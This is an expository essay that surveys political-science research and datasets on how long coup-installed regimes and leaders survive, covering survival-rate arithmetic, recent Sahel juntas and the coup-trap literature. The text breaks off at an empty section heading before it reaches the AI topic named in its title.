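# How long coup-installed regimes last, why most lose power, and which causes AI could remove

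## What a coup-installed regime is and how its survival is measured

A coup d'état is an illegal, open attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting head of government. Qi's *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024) counts 491 attempts since 1950. About half succeeded, and about 45 percent of all attempts took place in Africa. Some governments installed by coups have lasted for decades, while others fell to the next group of officers within months. Explaining the difference first requires defining what counts as losing power, because a coup may remove one general and leave his colleagues in charge.

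### Coups and their kinds

The standard definition comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which merged fourteen earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events and discarded more than 800 of them. It defines a coup as an illegal and visible attempt by members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive, whether or not anyone dies. A Nepalese police revolt over bad food rations is a mutiny because it did not target the chief executive, and the Tanzanian army's removal of Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979 is an invasion because the army was foreign. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 qualifies because Iranians carried it out, although it would probably not have happened without the CIA.

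Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held it for three, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, since outsiders can rarely establish what plotters wanted. Under this rule, a junta (a governing council of officers) that collapses on its fifth day is recorded as a failed coup, so figures on regime survival leave out the shortest-lived governments.

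In a regime-change coup, the plotters replace the whole ruling group. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) describes a clear case in Iraq in July 1968, when army officers and Ba'ath Party members overthrew President Abdul Rahman Arif. The three main plotters took the presidency and the interior and defence ministries. In a reshuffling coup, the plotters replace the leader but leave the ruling group in power. In August 1985, for example, Nigerian officers replaced General Muhammadu Buhari with another general from the same military government.

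Buhari had taken power in a coup less than two years before, so the 1985 coup was also a counter-coup, meaning a coup against rulers who took power by coup. A counter-coup can also remove the whole ruling group, as when officers in Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, overthrew Colonel Saye Zerbo in November 1982, two years after he had seized power.

In an autocoup, by contrast, a leader already in office illegally extends his power. Peru's elected president Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress in 1992, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree, and a new constitution the next year let him run for a second term. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such seizures from their list because the executive stays in office. Qi defines autocoups more narrowly, as staying in office past the end of a mandated term, and counts 110 attempts from 1945 to 2024, of which 87 succeeded. This definition still includes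 extensions that look legal on paper, such as the one extra term that Argentina's Carlos Menem won through a constitutional amendment. Rulers of this kind make a useful comparison group, but they did not come to power by coup.

A coup-installed regime is a government whose ruling group first took power in a successful coup, whoever leads it now. Army officers overthrew Egypt's monarchy in 1952, and the regime they founded lasted through several leaders. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from the inner circle, took over, and the same group kept ruling until 2011. Goldring and Matthews count 147 dictators who took power through regime-change coups between 1946 and 2020. Of these, 93 replaced another autocracy and 54 replaced a democracy.

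### Leaders, regimes and spells

Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set* defines a regime by its written or unwritten rules about which group leaders come from and who can influence the choice of leaders and policies. The regime ends when leaders start coming from a different group. Researchers can therefore measure a dictatorship's length by the leader's time in office, the regime's duration, or the autocratic spell, which is the unbroken run of years without democracy.

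Iran illustrates how these can differ, although its present regime came out of a revolution, not a coup. The country has had two autocracies since 1925. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy, his son Mohammad Reza Shah inherited it, and the revolution of 1979 ended it after 54 years. Clerics and Revolutionary Guard commanders then ran the Islamic Republic, first under Ruhollah Khomeini and then under Ali Khamenei. A US-Israeli strike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026 (Azizi 2026, *Tehran Games*). His son Mojtaba became supreme leader a week later (Hafezi and McDowall 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*).

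That makes five leaders, two regimes and one spell. As of December 2026, the spell has lasted 101 years and the current regime 47, and the current leader has held power for nine months. (Geddes and colleagues' data stop in 2010, but under their rule a regime continues when a son takes over with much the same elite around him.) A coup can happen without ending a leader's tenure, a regime or a spell. Powell and Thyne count Mosaddeq's fall in 1953 as a coup, but Geddes and colleagues hold that the Shah could choose governments all along, so they count the monarchy as uninterrupted.

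Many studies have used one of these measures as a stand-in for another, which causes large errors. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in post-war autocracies also ended the regime. Leaders are ousted after about seven years on average, half the average for regimes, so using leader data understates how long regimes last by about 50 percent.

Data on democratization can cause the opposite error, overstating how long regimes last. The usual source is Polity, which scores countries from −10 to 10 on how democratic their institutions are. If an autocracy ends only when its score reaches 7, the median length is 28 years, twice the 14-year median for regimes. More than half of all regime breakdowns led to another autocracy, and this method misses nearly all of them. For example, it misses General Idi Amin's overthrow of Uganda's civilian president, Milton Obote, in 1971, because executive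 power was about equally unconstrained under both men. The gap is widest for military regimes and for personalist ones, in which a single ruler holds discretionary power. The median regime of these types lasted 8 years, while the median spell in a second democracy-or-dictatorship dataset was 23. The choice of measure also changes what researchers conclude about economic crisis.

Some analysts have tried a more sensitive Polity variable, which starts a new period whenever a country's score moves by three points. It overcorrects, cutting the average duration to about eight years and classifying Iran's revolution as an episode of democratization.

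### What each dataset counts

Each entry is a coup in two of the main datasets, a leader in two others and a regime in one. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, the newer of the two coup datasets, which adds information on who the plotters were and what they wanted.

| Dataset | One entry is | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | a coup attempt, successful or failed | 457 attempts, 227 of them successful, for 1950–2010; since extended |
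| Colpus | a coup attempt, sorted into regime-change and reshuffling coups | from 1946 |
| Archigos | one leader's time in office, with entry, exit and fate afterwards | leaders worldwide since 1875 |
| Svolik | one leader's time in office, with term limits marked | post-war dictatorships |
| Geddes and colleagues | one autocratic regime, with its dates and the way it ended | 280 regimes, 1946–2010, in countries of over a million people |

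Coup lists still differ in which events they include. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois added 67 events to its list in a single update, 47 of which it found by reviewing Colpus, another list.

### When one officer ousts another

These choices matter most for coups inside military governments. Geddes and colleagues count only a change of leader if the new man belongs to the ousted leader's inner circle. If the leadership group changes too, for instance because officers from a different ethnic group take over, they count the regime as ended, even though the military stays in power. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, which builds on their regime dates, adds a rule for officers who promise elections as they take over. It treats such a coup as a reshuffle within the regime, because nobody can know at the time whether the elections will take place. It counts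 the coup as a regime change only if the officers actually hand power to civilians.

In Bolivia, for example, General René Barrientos took power in 1964 and died in office in 1969. Over the next nine years, the presidency changed hands by force five times.

| Date | Lost power | Took power | Regime change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1969 | Luis Adolfo Siles, Barrientos's civilian successor | General Alfredo Ovando | Yes |
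| October 1970 | Ovando | General Juan José Torres | No |
| August 1971 | Torres | Colonel Hugo Banzer | Yes |
| July 1978 | Banzer | General Juan Pereda | No |
| November 1978 | Pereda | General David Padilla | No |

Ovando and Torres both ruled when the army's commanders governed collectively, so the coup between their presidencies did not end the regime. Banzer, an exiled former officer, returned with a right-wing faction of the army and two political parties and set up a government under his personal control. Counting leaders gives five losses of power in these years, while counting regimes gives two. Another well-known dataset, by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, classifies a dictatorship as military if its leader ever wore a uniform. Inferring regimes from those labels would give one long military government from 1964 to 1979 and no losses of power.

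The same rule also blurs the line between military and personalist regimes. Geddes and colleagues call a regime military only if other officers can constrain the leader, so they class the government of a strongman such as Amin, who pushed those officers aside, as personalist. Cheibub and his co-authors don't separate the two, so they count more than twice as many country-years of military rule as Geddes and colleagues do.

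Cases like Bolivia's are common. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006, of which 40 were reshuffles and 38 were regime changes. Roughly half of the successful coups in that period would therefore count as a failure in leader data but as little or nothing in regime data. The list has some errors. For example, it shows Upper Volta's Sangoulé Lamizana as ousted in both 1974 and 1980, though he was president throughout the years between. A few such errors would not change the roughly even split.

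### Annual risk of loss

To compare governments of very different ages, researchers work with the annual risk of loss, written h. It is the probability that a leader or regime in power at the start of a year loses power during it. If h is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, the chance of getting through two is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and the chance of surviving to year t is

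S(t) = (1 − h)^t

A regime's mean duration can be estimated by adding the probabilities that it begins each year in power. These are 1 for the first year, 1 − h for the second, (1 − h)^2 for the third, and so on, and they add up to 1/h. The mean is therefore about 1/h years, and slightly less in practice because a regime can fall partway through a year.

Geddes and colleagues estimate that about 13 percent of military regimes fail each year. At a constant rate, these regimes would last just under eight years on average (1/0.13), with half gone in about five years and a quarter lasting more than ten. Their leaders lose power at a higher rate, between 16 and 20 percent a year depending on the dataset, which implies a mean of five or six years in office. The leader rates are somewhat low because they cover only people in office on 1 January, which excludes leaders such as Pereda, who governed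 Bolivia from July to November 1978.

h may not be constant. Qi's survival curves for leaders who took power by coup drop steeply at the start, but Goldring and Matthews cite work by Jun Koga Sudduth which found that the risk of a further coup is temporarily lower just after such a leader takes power. The average risk across regimes can also fall with age even if no individual regime becomes safer. If half of all new regimes face a 30 percent risk every year and the other half 5 percent, the average risk in the first year is 17.5 percent. By the sixth year most of the fragile regimes have gone, and the average risk among those left is under 10 percent.

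### Regimes still in power

Some regimes have not ended yet, so their total duration is unknown. Statisticians call such cases censored. Of the 280 regimes in Geddes and colleagues' dataset, 54 were still in power in 2010, including some of the longest-lived, such as China's.

Of three hypothetical regimes, one fell after two years, one fell after four, and the third is still in power after thirty. Averaging only the two finished cases gives three years, which ignores the most durable regime. Treating the third as if it ended today gives an average of twelve years, which is also too low because that regime will last longer than thirty years by some unknown amount. The usual remedy is to divide the number of endings by the total years all three have been in power. Two endings in 36 years give an annual rate of ending, h, of about 5.6 percent and a mean duration of 18 years. With only three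 cases, this estimate is very uncertain.

The same calculation can be applied to the real data, which cover 4,587 country-years. If 54 of the 280 regimes had not ended, 226 had, which gives a risk of about 4.9 percent a year and a mean duration of roughly 20 years. If that risk were constant, half of all regimes would end within about 14 years, the median that Geddes and colleagues report. The match supports the arithmetic, but a single rate for every kind of autocracy hides a great deal of variation.

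Researchers who study how long leaders last also have to decide which exits to treat as losses of power. Qi counts a leader as ousted after a coup, an assassination or a resignation under pressure, and as censored after a natural death, an election defeat or a handover to a chosen successor. A general who dies naturally after twenty years in power adds twenty years of survival and no loss to the data. The method also assumes that censored governments, including those still in power when the data end, face the same risk as others that have lasted as long. That is doubtful for a general who hands over to a chosen successor, since he may have stepped aside because he expected a coup.

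## How long coup-installed rulers and regimes have lasted

Zhu Qi's *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (2024) counts 491 coup attempts between 1950 and 2023 in Powell and Thyne's list, and plotters took power in 245 of them. The period covers more than 12,000 country-years, so the average country had one attempt about every 24 years. Eleven countries account for 154 of the attempts, led by Bolivia with 23. Haiti and Venezuela each had 13 attempts, of which nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela.

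The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which starts in 1945 and uses a broader definition than Powell and Thyne, counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts up to early 2026. Its success rate of about 54 percent is close to Powell and Thyne's 50 percent. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they were about to revise their data substantially, so their totals may soon change.

### From coups to regimes

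A successful coup does not always produce a dictatorship. The 147 dictators Goldring and Matthews count came from 169 regime-change coups, 109 against autocracies and 60 against democracies. Twenty-two of the coups left no new dictator in the data, which can happen when officers hand power to civilians soon after taking it.

*How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, draws on 280 regimes and finds that 45 percent of dictatorships began with a coup. In *Paths to Power*, her review of the book in Majalla, Anna Grzymala-Busse reports that about a third of dictatorships end in a coup and about a quarter in an election. Coups start more dictatorships than they end partly because they also overthrow democracies.

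### How long the leaders stay

Zhu Qi finds that leaders installed by a coup (141 leaders) stayed in office for about 5.4 years on average, compared with 10.8 years for leaders who extended their rule through an autocoup (72 leaders). The study counts a coup leader's time from the day he takes power, but an autocoup leader's only from the day his lawful term would have ended. Xi Jinping, for example, took office in 2013 and removed China's presidential term limits in 2018, but the study counts his time from 2023, when his second term would have run out. Counting all of an autocoup leader's years in office would widen the gap.

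The two groups come from different kinds of country, so Zhu Qi also fits a Cox model, the standard regression for survival data, to control for income, growth, population, level of democracy, political violence and the leader's age. The hazard ratio is 2.42, meaning that coup-installed leaders faced nearly two and a half times the other group's risk of being ousted at the same point in their rule. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 1.5 to 4, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

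The data behind the model include 794 yearly records of coup-installed leaders, 72 of which end in an ousting, or about 9 percent a year. For autocoup leaders the figures are 27 out of 734, or a little under 4 percent. At 9 percent a year, a ruler would last about eleven years on average before being ousted.

Actual tenures averaged half that, 5.4 years, because half of the coup leaders had not been forced out. Some died in office, some handed power to a chosen successor or an elected government, and some were still ruling when the data ended. The average would understate how long a coup leader who wanted to stay could expect to keep power if those who left voluntarily had faced the same risk of being forced out as the rest, but that is doubtful.

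The comparison with autocoups probably exaggerates how much the route to power matters. An autocoup leader is counted only if his extended time in office has lasted six months. If coup leaders are counted under the usual seven-day rule, their average includes early failures that the autocoup average leaves out. If a fifth of coup leaders fell within their first six months, for example, dropping them would raise the coup average from 5.4 years to about 6.7. An autocoup leader has also had years in office to choose his generals and ministers, and a leader who was never secure would be unlikely to get that far. Zhu Qi compiled the list of autocoups alone and asks other researchers to refine it.

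A cruder comparison, using the Archigos data on leaders, shows a similar pattern. Between 1945 and 2015, 308 leaders entered office irregularly, through a coup or another route such as a rebellion, and 158 of them (51 percent) also left irregularly. Of the 1,472 leaders who entered by the regular route, 213 (14 percent) left irregularly.

### Military regimes compared with parties, monarchies and strongmen

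Geddes and colleagues report that leaders of military regimes lose power at a rate of 16 to 20 percent a year, about twice Zhu Qi's 9 percent. Much of the difference comes from what counts as a loss. Geddes and colleagues leave out only natural deaths and foreign invasions, so they count a general who holds an election and steps down, while Zhu Qi treats his exit as censored, not as a loss. The figure from Geddes and colleagues also covers a narrower group, because it excludes coup leaders who became strongmen.

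For each yearly risk h, the table below gives the chance of surviving t years, (1 − h)^t, and the mean duration, 1/h. The two rows marked "forced exits" use the rates from Zhu Qi's data, and the others use those of Geddes and colleagues.

| | Annual risk of loss | In power after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of a military regime | 16–20% | 33–42% | 11–17% | 1–3% | 5–6 years |
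| Military regime | 13% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 7.7 years |
| Coup-installed leader (forced exits) | 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 11 years |
| Monarch | 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 20 years |
| Leader after an autocoup (forced exits) | 3.7% | 83% | 69% | 47% | 27 years |
| Monarchy | 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 50 years |

Military regimes fail more than six times as often as monarchies and are less likely to survive the loss of a leader. They have 13 regime failures for every 16 to 20 leader losses, so if every regime failure also removes the leader, between two thirds and four fifths of leader losses end the regime. In monarchies the share is about two in five, because a brother or son usually takes the throne.

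Dominant-party dictatorships change leaders slightly more often than monarchies do, and the gap between the leader's risk of losing power and the regime's is wider, since a party can replace its leader and stay in power. Dictatorships with a hegemonic party last twice as long as those without one, according to Grzymala-Busse's review. Strongmen and their regimes, by contrast, lose power at similar rates, because few such regimes can find a successor. The Duvalier regime in Haiti, where a son succeeded his father, was an exception.

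The 13 percent figure describes military regimes, and many coup-installed regimes fall outside that category. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya by coup in 1969, but Geddes and colleagues classify his rule as personalist, so his four decades in power do not lower the military rate. The classification depends partly on how well the ruler did after the coup. Geddes and colleagues distinguish a strongman from an officer whose colleagues can still restrain him by asking, among other things, who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. A coup leader who defeats his fellow officers therefore drops out of the military category, leaving the rulers whose colleagues could still remove them. The 13 percent annual rate is probably too high for coup-installed regimes as a whole.

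Their average duration is therefore probably longer than 7.7 years. It is probably shorter than the average for all autocracies, about 14 years in Geddes and colleagues' data, because that average includes monarchies and the party states that came out of revolutions. This range is inferred from related types of regime, and a direct calculation could give any figure within it.

### From sixteen days to more than forty years

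Individual cases vary widely around these averages. Colonel Alberto Natusch Busch seized power in Bolivia on 1 November 1979 and gave it up sixteen days later. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba led the officers who overthrew the elected president in January 2022, and another coup removed him that September.

Some coup-installed governments are brief because they choose to give up power. Officers in Niger removed President Mamadou Tandja in February 2010, after he had tried to stay on for an unconstitutional third term, and an elected president took over fourteen months later.

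Other juntas have stayed far longer than they first planned. The officers who took over Chile in 1973 meant to rotate the presidency among themselves, but General Augusto Pinochet consolidated power and remained president until 1990. Gaddafi took Libya with only a few allies and 48 rounds of ammunition, according to Grzymala-Busse's review, and ruled for 42 years until rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. Teodoro Obiang, who overthrew his uncle in Equatorial Guinea in August 1979, surpassed Gaddafi's time in power in 2021.

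Regimes can outlast their founders. The Ba'athist government that came to power in Iraq in 1968 passed from Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr to Saddam Hussein in 1979 and lasted 35 years, until the American-led invasion of 2003. The regime that Egypt's officers founded in 1952 lasted 59 years.

Cases like Gaddafi's are hard to explain if every coup leader faces the same yearly risk of leaving office. An average of 5.4 years in office implies that about 18 percent leave each year. At that rate, a leader's chance of lasting 42 years would be roughly one in 4,000. A few hundred men have taken power by coup since 1950, so most likely none would have lasted that long, but at least two have.

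The better explanation is that coup leaders differ greatly in how secure they are. Many fall early, although some are briefly protected from further coups just after taking power. A minority become very hard to remove, and their long tenures raise the average. Even if coup leaders faced a constant 18 percent risk of losing power each year, half would be gone within four years, and the true median tenure is probably shorter.

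### The record since 1789

Most of these figures describe the decades after 1945. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and colonies between 1789 and 2016. Djuve and colleagues define a regime much as Geddes and colleagues do, but they accept smaller changes in the rules for choosing leaders as the start of a new one. For the years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues have 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues have 487 (280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes). Dividing the same period into nearly twice as many regimes makes the average duration about half as long.

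Iran shows the effect of the lower threshold. Geddes and colleagues code the Pahlavi monarchy as one regime that lasted 54 years. Djuve and colleagues split it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the 1953 coup against Mosaddeq, reasoning that an elected prime minister had held real power before the coup and the Shah ruled personally after it. The Shah's last 25 years therefore count as a coup-installed regime in Djuve and colleagues' coding, but as part of the longer monarchy in Geddes and colleagues' coding.

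Coups by the military and by other insiders have together ended more regimes in the long historical record than any other cause. Regime-ending coups were most frequent in the 1960s and 1970s, but they were also common in the 1840s, 1850s and 1930s. Haiti had twelve coups before the United States occupied it in 1915. Spain went through 16 regimes between Napoleon's occupation in 1808 and the constitutional monarchy of 1876, averaging a little over four years each, although not all of them began with a coup. Bolivia has had 45 regimes over the whole period, compared with seven in Sweden.

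Regime breakdowns of all kinds have followed a similar pattern. Djuve and colleagues tested statistically for sudden changes in the share of countries whose regime broke down each year, and found them in 1798, 1881, 1913 and 1995. Breakdowns were frequent from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, and less frequent from 1881 to 1913 and since 1995. About a fifth of all regimes broke down in 1848, while the share stayed between 1 and 5 percent a year from 1880 to the First World War.

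Geddes and colleagues' rates cover 1946 to 2010, and about three quarters of that period falls in the second wave. A military regime founded in the calmer years since 1995 may face a lower risk than 13 percent. The decline could also mean that plotters now attempt coups only where they expect to keep power. Newer regimes would then look safer even if the risk in any given country had not changed.

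Researchers could also use Djuve and colleagues' long dataset to calculate how long coup-installed regimes last on average, for which the post-war figures give only a range. The dataset records when each regime began, to the day where possible, and how the previous one ended, so they could pick out every regime that followed a coup and measure how long it lasted.

### Coup-installed governments today

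The table lists rulers who took power by coup, in the order they took it, along with the latest election held or promised. The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Guinea-Bissau were in power at the end of November 2026. The other entries run to the dates shown.

| Country | Power seized | Ruler | Elections since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | August 1979 | Teodoro Obiang | Won repeatedly, most recently in November 2022 |
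| Egypt | July 2013 | Abdel Fattah el-Sisi | Won in 2014, 2018 and 2023 |
| Mali | August 2020, then May 2021 | Assimi Goïta | None; postponed to the end of the decade |
| Myanmar | February 2021 | Min Aung Hlaing | Phased election under army rule from December 2025 |
| Chad | April 2021 | Mahamat Déby | Won in May 2024 |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Mamady Doumbouya | Won in December 2025 |
| Sudan | October 2021 | Abdel Fattah al-Burhan | None; civil war since April 2023 |
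| Burkina Faso | January 2022, then September 2022 | Ibrahim Traoré | None; due by July 2024, now 2029 at the earliest |
| Niger | July 2023 | Abdourahamane Tiani | None; army rule until at least 2030 |
| Gabon | August 2023 | Brice Oligui Nguema | Won in April 2025 |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | Michael Randrianirina | Promised within two years of the coup |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Horta N'Tam | Due on 6 December 2026, postponed indefinitely |

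Some of these cases are disputed. Not every scholar calls Déby's takeover in Chad a coup. He took power after rebels killed his father, the president, and the army set aside the constitutional line of succession. In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló announced his own overthrow just before election results came out. His opponents suspected him of staging it to avoid defeat, which he denies. If they were right, it began as something close to an autocoup, but the officers have since turned on him. *Guinée Bissau* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report on allAfrica, says they were purging his associates from the army and the government in October 2026, after he had declared himself a candidate for president.

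Under the rules of Geddes and colleagues, an election ends a coup-installed regime only if someone other than the incumbent or an ally wins and takes office. Sisi, Déby, Doumbouya and Oligui Nguema all won the elections that followed their seizures of power, so by that rule each still led the regime he had founded. Such elections became common after 1990, which makes it more tempting to count a return to elections as the end of military rule. Doing so would make these regimes look much shorter than they are.

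In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, juntas have not held the elections they promised. Global Rift's *The Sahel's Juntas Promised Security. They Delivered a Siege* (2026) traces the delays. Traoré promised a vote in Burkina Faso by July 2024, but a national dialogue that May extended his rule to 2029 and allowed him to run in the next election. In Niger, a new charter gave Tiani a five-year term in March 2025. Goïta led both of Mali's coups. The second replaced the leader but not the ruling group, so the regime dates from August 2020.

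By December 2026, the military regimes in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had completed six, four and three years in power. If each had a 13 percent chance of losing power each year, the chance that all three would last that long would be 0.87^13, or about one in six, so their survival is unremarkable. The real odds were better than that, because a list of governments still in power leaves out those that have already fallen. For example, the table shows Damiba's eight months in power in Burkina Faso only as an earlier date.

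Niger's junta also nearly lost power. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Tiani across the capital, Niamey, for several hours before the defence ministry announced that it had regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

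## The view that poverty, economic crisis and earlier coups bring them down

Niger is one of the poorest countries in the world, and officers there had already seized power in 2010 when General Tiani did so in 2023. His junta nearly fell in August 2026, which would not surprise scholars who favour structural explanations. They hold that a country's income, recent growth and history of coups largely set the risk any government there faces, whoever leads it. Coup-installed regimes tend to start badly on all three, because most govern poor countries, many take over during a slump, and all have just taken power in a coup.

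### Separating two effects

Poor countries have more coups, but the link could run either way, since a coup may frighten off investors and leave the country poorer. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, tried to separate the two effects using data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They estimated two equations together, one for coups and one for economic growth, and let each outcome influence the other. Alesina, Ozler and colleagues (1992), in *Political Instability and Economic Growth*, applied the same technique to much the same data and set out how it works. In simplified form, the equations are

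c = a × y + other causes of coups

y = b × c + other causes of growth

Here y is growth in a given year and c is the country's underlying propensity to have a coup. Nobody can observe c directly, so in the model a coup happens whenever c rises above zero. The number a measures the effect of growth on coups, and b measures the effect of coups on growth.

Researchers cannot separate a from b using only figures on coups and growth. They also need one variable that affects growth but has no direct effect on coups, and another that affects coups but has no direct effect on growth. Alesina and colleagues used primary school enrolment for the first. If countries with more children in school grow faster and have fewer coups, and schooling affects coups only through growth, researchers can estimate a from the drop in coups. For the second, they used recent changes of cabinet and government. The estimates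 depend on these assumptions. If educated citizens are better at resisting a junta, for example, schooling affects coups directly and the first assumption fails.

Londregan and Poole found that poverty strongly raised the probability of a coup, while coups had little effect on later growth. Even after they allowed for low income, a coup made further coups more likely, a pattern known as the coup trap. The Globalist's *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (2005), an extract adapted from a book by the economist Benjamin Friedman, reports that in the classic coup-trap study each doubling of income per head cut the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. Londregan and Poole concluded that even dictators who care nothing for their citizens have good reason to want growth.

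### How one coup leads to another

Coup plotters use the army that the state already has, so they don't need to fund and arm a force for years as rebels do. Collier and Hoeffler (2005) argue in *Coup Traps* that the main obstacle for plotters is therefore the loyalty of other soldiers, which depends partly on whether those soldiers think the government has a right to rule. A government can earn that right by winning an election or a civil war, or by lasting so long that people take it for granted. A new junta has done none of these things. It also has to justify taking power by force, and other officers can then use the same justification against it.

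Officers also learn from a coup that it can be done. Plotters have to sound one another out in secret, and each risks prison or death if the others hold back. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, point out that a recent coup shows officers can overcome this problem, which makes the next one easier to organise. Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, describes an "atmosphere of crisis" in countries with repeated coups, where people, including politicians and journalists, widely expect an unpopular president to fall soon, and plotters take advantage of that expectation.

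The last step is that a coup may slow economic growth, which could then make another coup more likely. Early studies disagree about the effect on growth. Londregan and Poole found that coups did almost no damage to it. Alesina and colleagues found that instability reduced growth, even when they counted only coups, and attributed the difference mainly to their additional controls, such as world growth and schooling. A more recent estimate supports them. In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Tucker and Aya (2026) estimate that a coup lowers growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the next five years, partly because of economic sanctions.

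Ghana went through something like this whole cycle of economic crisis and coups. At independence in 1957 it had the highest average income in West Africa, but it depended heavily on cocoa, whose world price fell sharply in the mid-1960s. The army overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. Ghana then had five military governments in 15 years, and over roughly the same period its cocoa output fell by half.

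Collier and Hoeffler tested the coup trap on African countries between 1960 and 2001, using 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups. The average country faced a 10.4 percent chance of at least one plot each year. The average time since the last plot was nearly nine years, and doubling it cut the risk by 62.7 percent, to roughly 4 percent a year. Doubling income per head cut the risk of a plot by only 14.3 percent. The Globalist gives a much larger effect, 40 to 70 percent, but for successful coups. Collier and Hoeffler also found that plots in poorer countries were more likely to become attempts, and that those attempts were more likely to succeed.

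Their figures also suggest that the economic part of the trap is weak. Four extra percentage points of growth lowered the risk of a plot by 7.5 percent. At that rate, the 2.3-point loss of growth that Tucker and Aya attribute to a coup would raise the risk by a little over 4 percent, for instance from 10.4 to 10.9 percent a year. This calculation is rough because it combines two studies with different countries and methods, but most of the danger after a coup seems to come from soldiers' loyalties and expectations.

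One weakness of the African data is that governments announce most foiled plots, and some may have invented plots to get rid of rivals. The time since the last event still mattered when Collier and Hoeffler looked only at attempts or only at successful coups, and when they switched from 73-day periods to whole years. Income and growth lost their statistical significance in the whole-year analysis.

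### Repeated coups or vulnerable countries

Coups could cluster in the same countries even if no coup ever caused another. Suppose one country in ten faces a 20 percent risk of a coup every year and the other nine face 1 percent. The average risk is then 2.9 percent. If a coup happens, there is about a 69 percent chance that it was in the vulnerable country, so the expected risk there the following year is about 14 percent. A researcher who compared countries with and without a recent coup would conclude that a coup multiplies the risk by about five, although in this example it has no effect.

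The political scientist Aaron Belkin and the sociologist Evan Schofer tried to measure the lasting weaknesses that put a country at risk of a coup, separately from triggers such as recessions. According to Brosio (2025), in *The Coup Trap*, their measure combined a country's past coups, the strength of its civil society and the legitimacy of its regime, and it predicted coups well across many countries. But because it includes past coups, it cannot show whether earlier coups cause later ones or are only a symptom of those weaknesses.

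A better test compares each country only with itself at other times. Gassebner and colleagues ran such a test as part of a much larger study. They had found 42 earlier studies with little agreement on what to control for, which leaves researchers free to pick the controls that suit their theory. So they tested 66 proposed causes in more than three million regressions on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every regression included the most commonly used variables, such as income, growth and past coups, along with different combinations of the rest. They called a cause robust if more than 90 percent of the distribution of its estimated effect fell on the same side of zero.

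When Gassebner and colleagues compared countries within the same region, a past coup and the time since the last coup both passed this test. Neither passed once each country had its own baseline. The researchers attribute the failure of the past-coup measure to a lack of variation, because a country that has had one coup has a past coup in every later year. The three terms for the time since the last coup each failed the test, but together they still mattered in most of the models. Some of the trap therefore seems to be real, though part of the pattern in simpler comparisons probably reflects differences between countries. Collier and Hoeffler say that coup-prone countries are stuck in the aftermath of earlier plots and are not permanently different from others, but their main model has no country baselines, so it cannot settle the point.

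If the coup trap is real, a regime that survives its first decade becomes much safer as the coup that installed it recedes into the past, but if lasting weaknesses explain the pattern, the regime may be nearly as exposed in its tenth year as in its first. The trap also implies that the danger is greatest straight after a takeover, which contradicts Sudduth's finding of a temporary lull.

### How some countries escaped

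Latin America has had long runs of coups and several lasting exits from them. Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, studied 18 Latin American countries across the twentieth century. Recent coups made officers more likely to overthrow a president, and open political competition ended the cycle of coups. Where competition was open, a president's risk of overthrow was substantially lower on average and stayed about the same over time. Without open competition, the risk started higher and declined over time.

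In his later book, Lehoucq covers more than 320 coups between 1900 and 2014, a little under half of which removed the president. About half a dozen countries stopped having repeated coups, by one of two routes. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attempts to overthrow them and negotiated a return to elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled civilian opponents, and set up dictatorships that lasted for decades. A country can therefore stop having coups without becoming freer, and the second route is the obvious one for a junta that wants to stay in power.

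It is harder to tell whether open competition prevents coups or takes hold only where the army has already withdrawn from politics. Evidence from outside the region is also less encouraging. In models that Gassebner and colleagues ran on 164 countries, democracies did not have a reliably lower risk of a coup, although countries with many democratic neighbours did.

### Being poor and getting poorer

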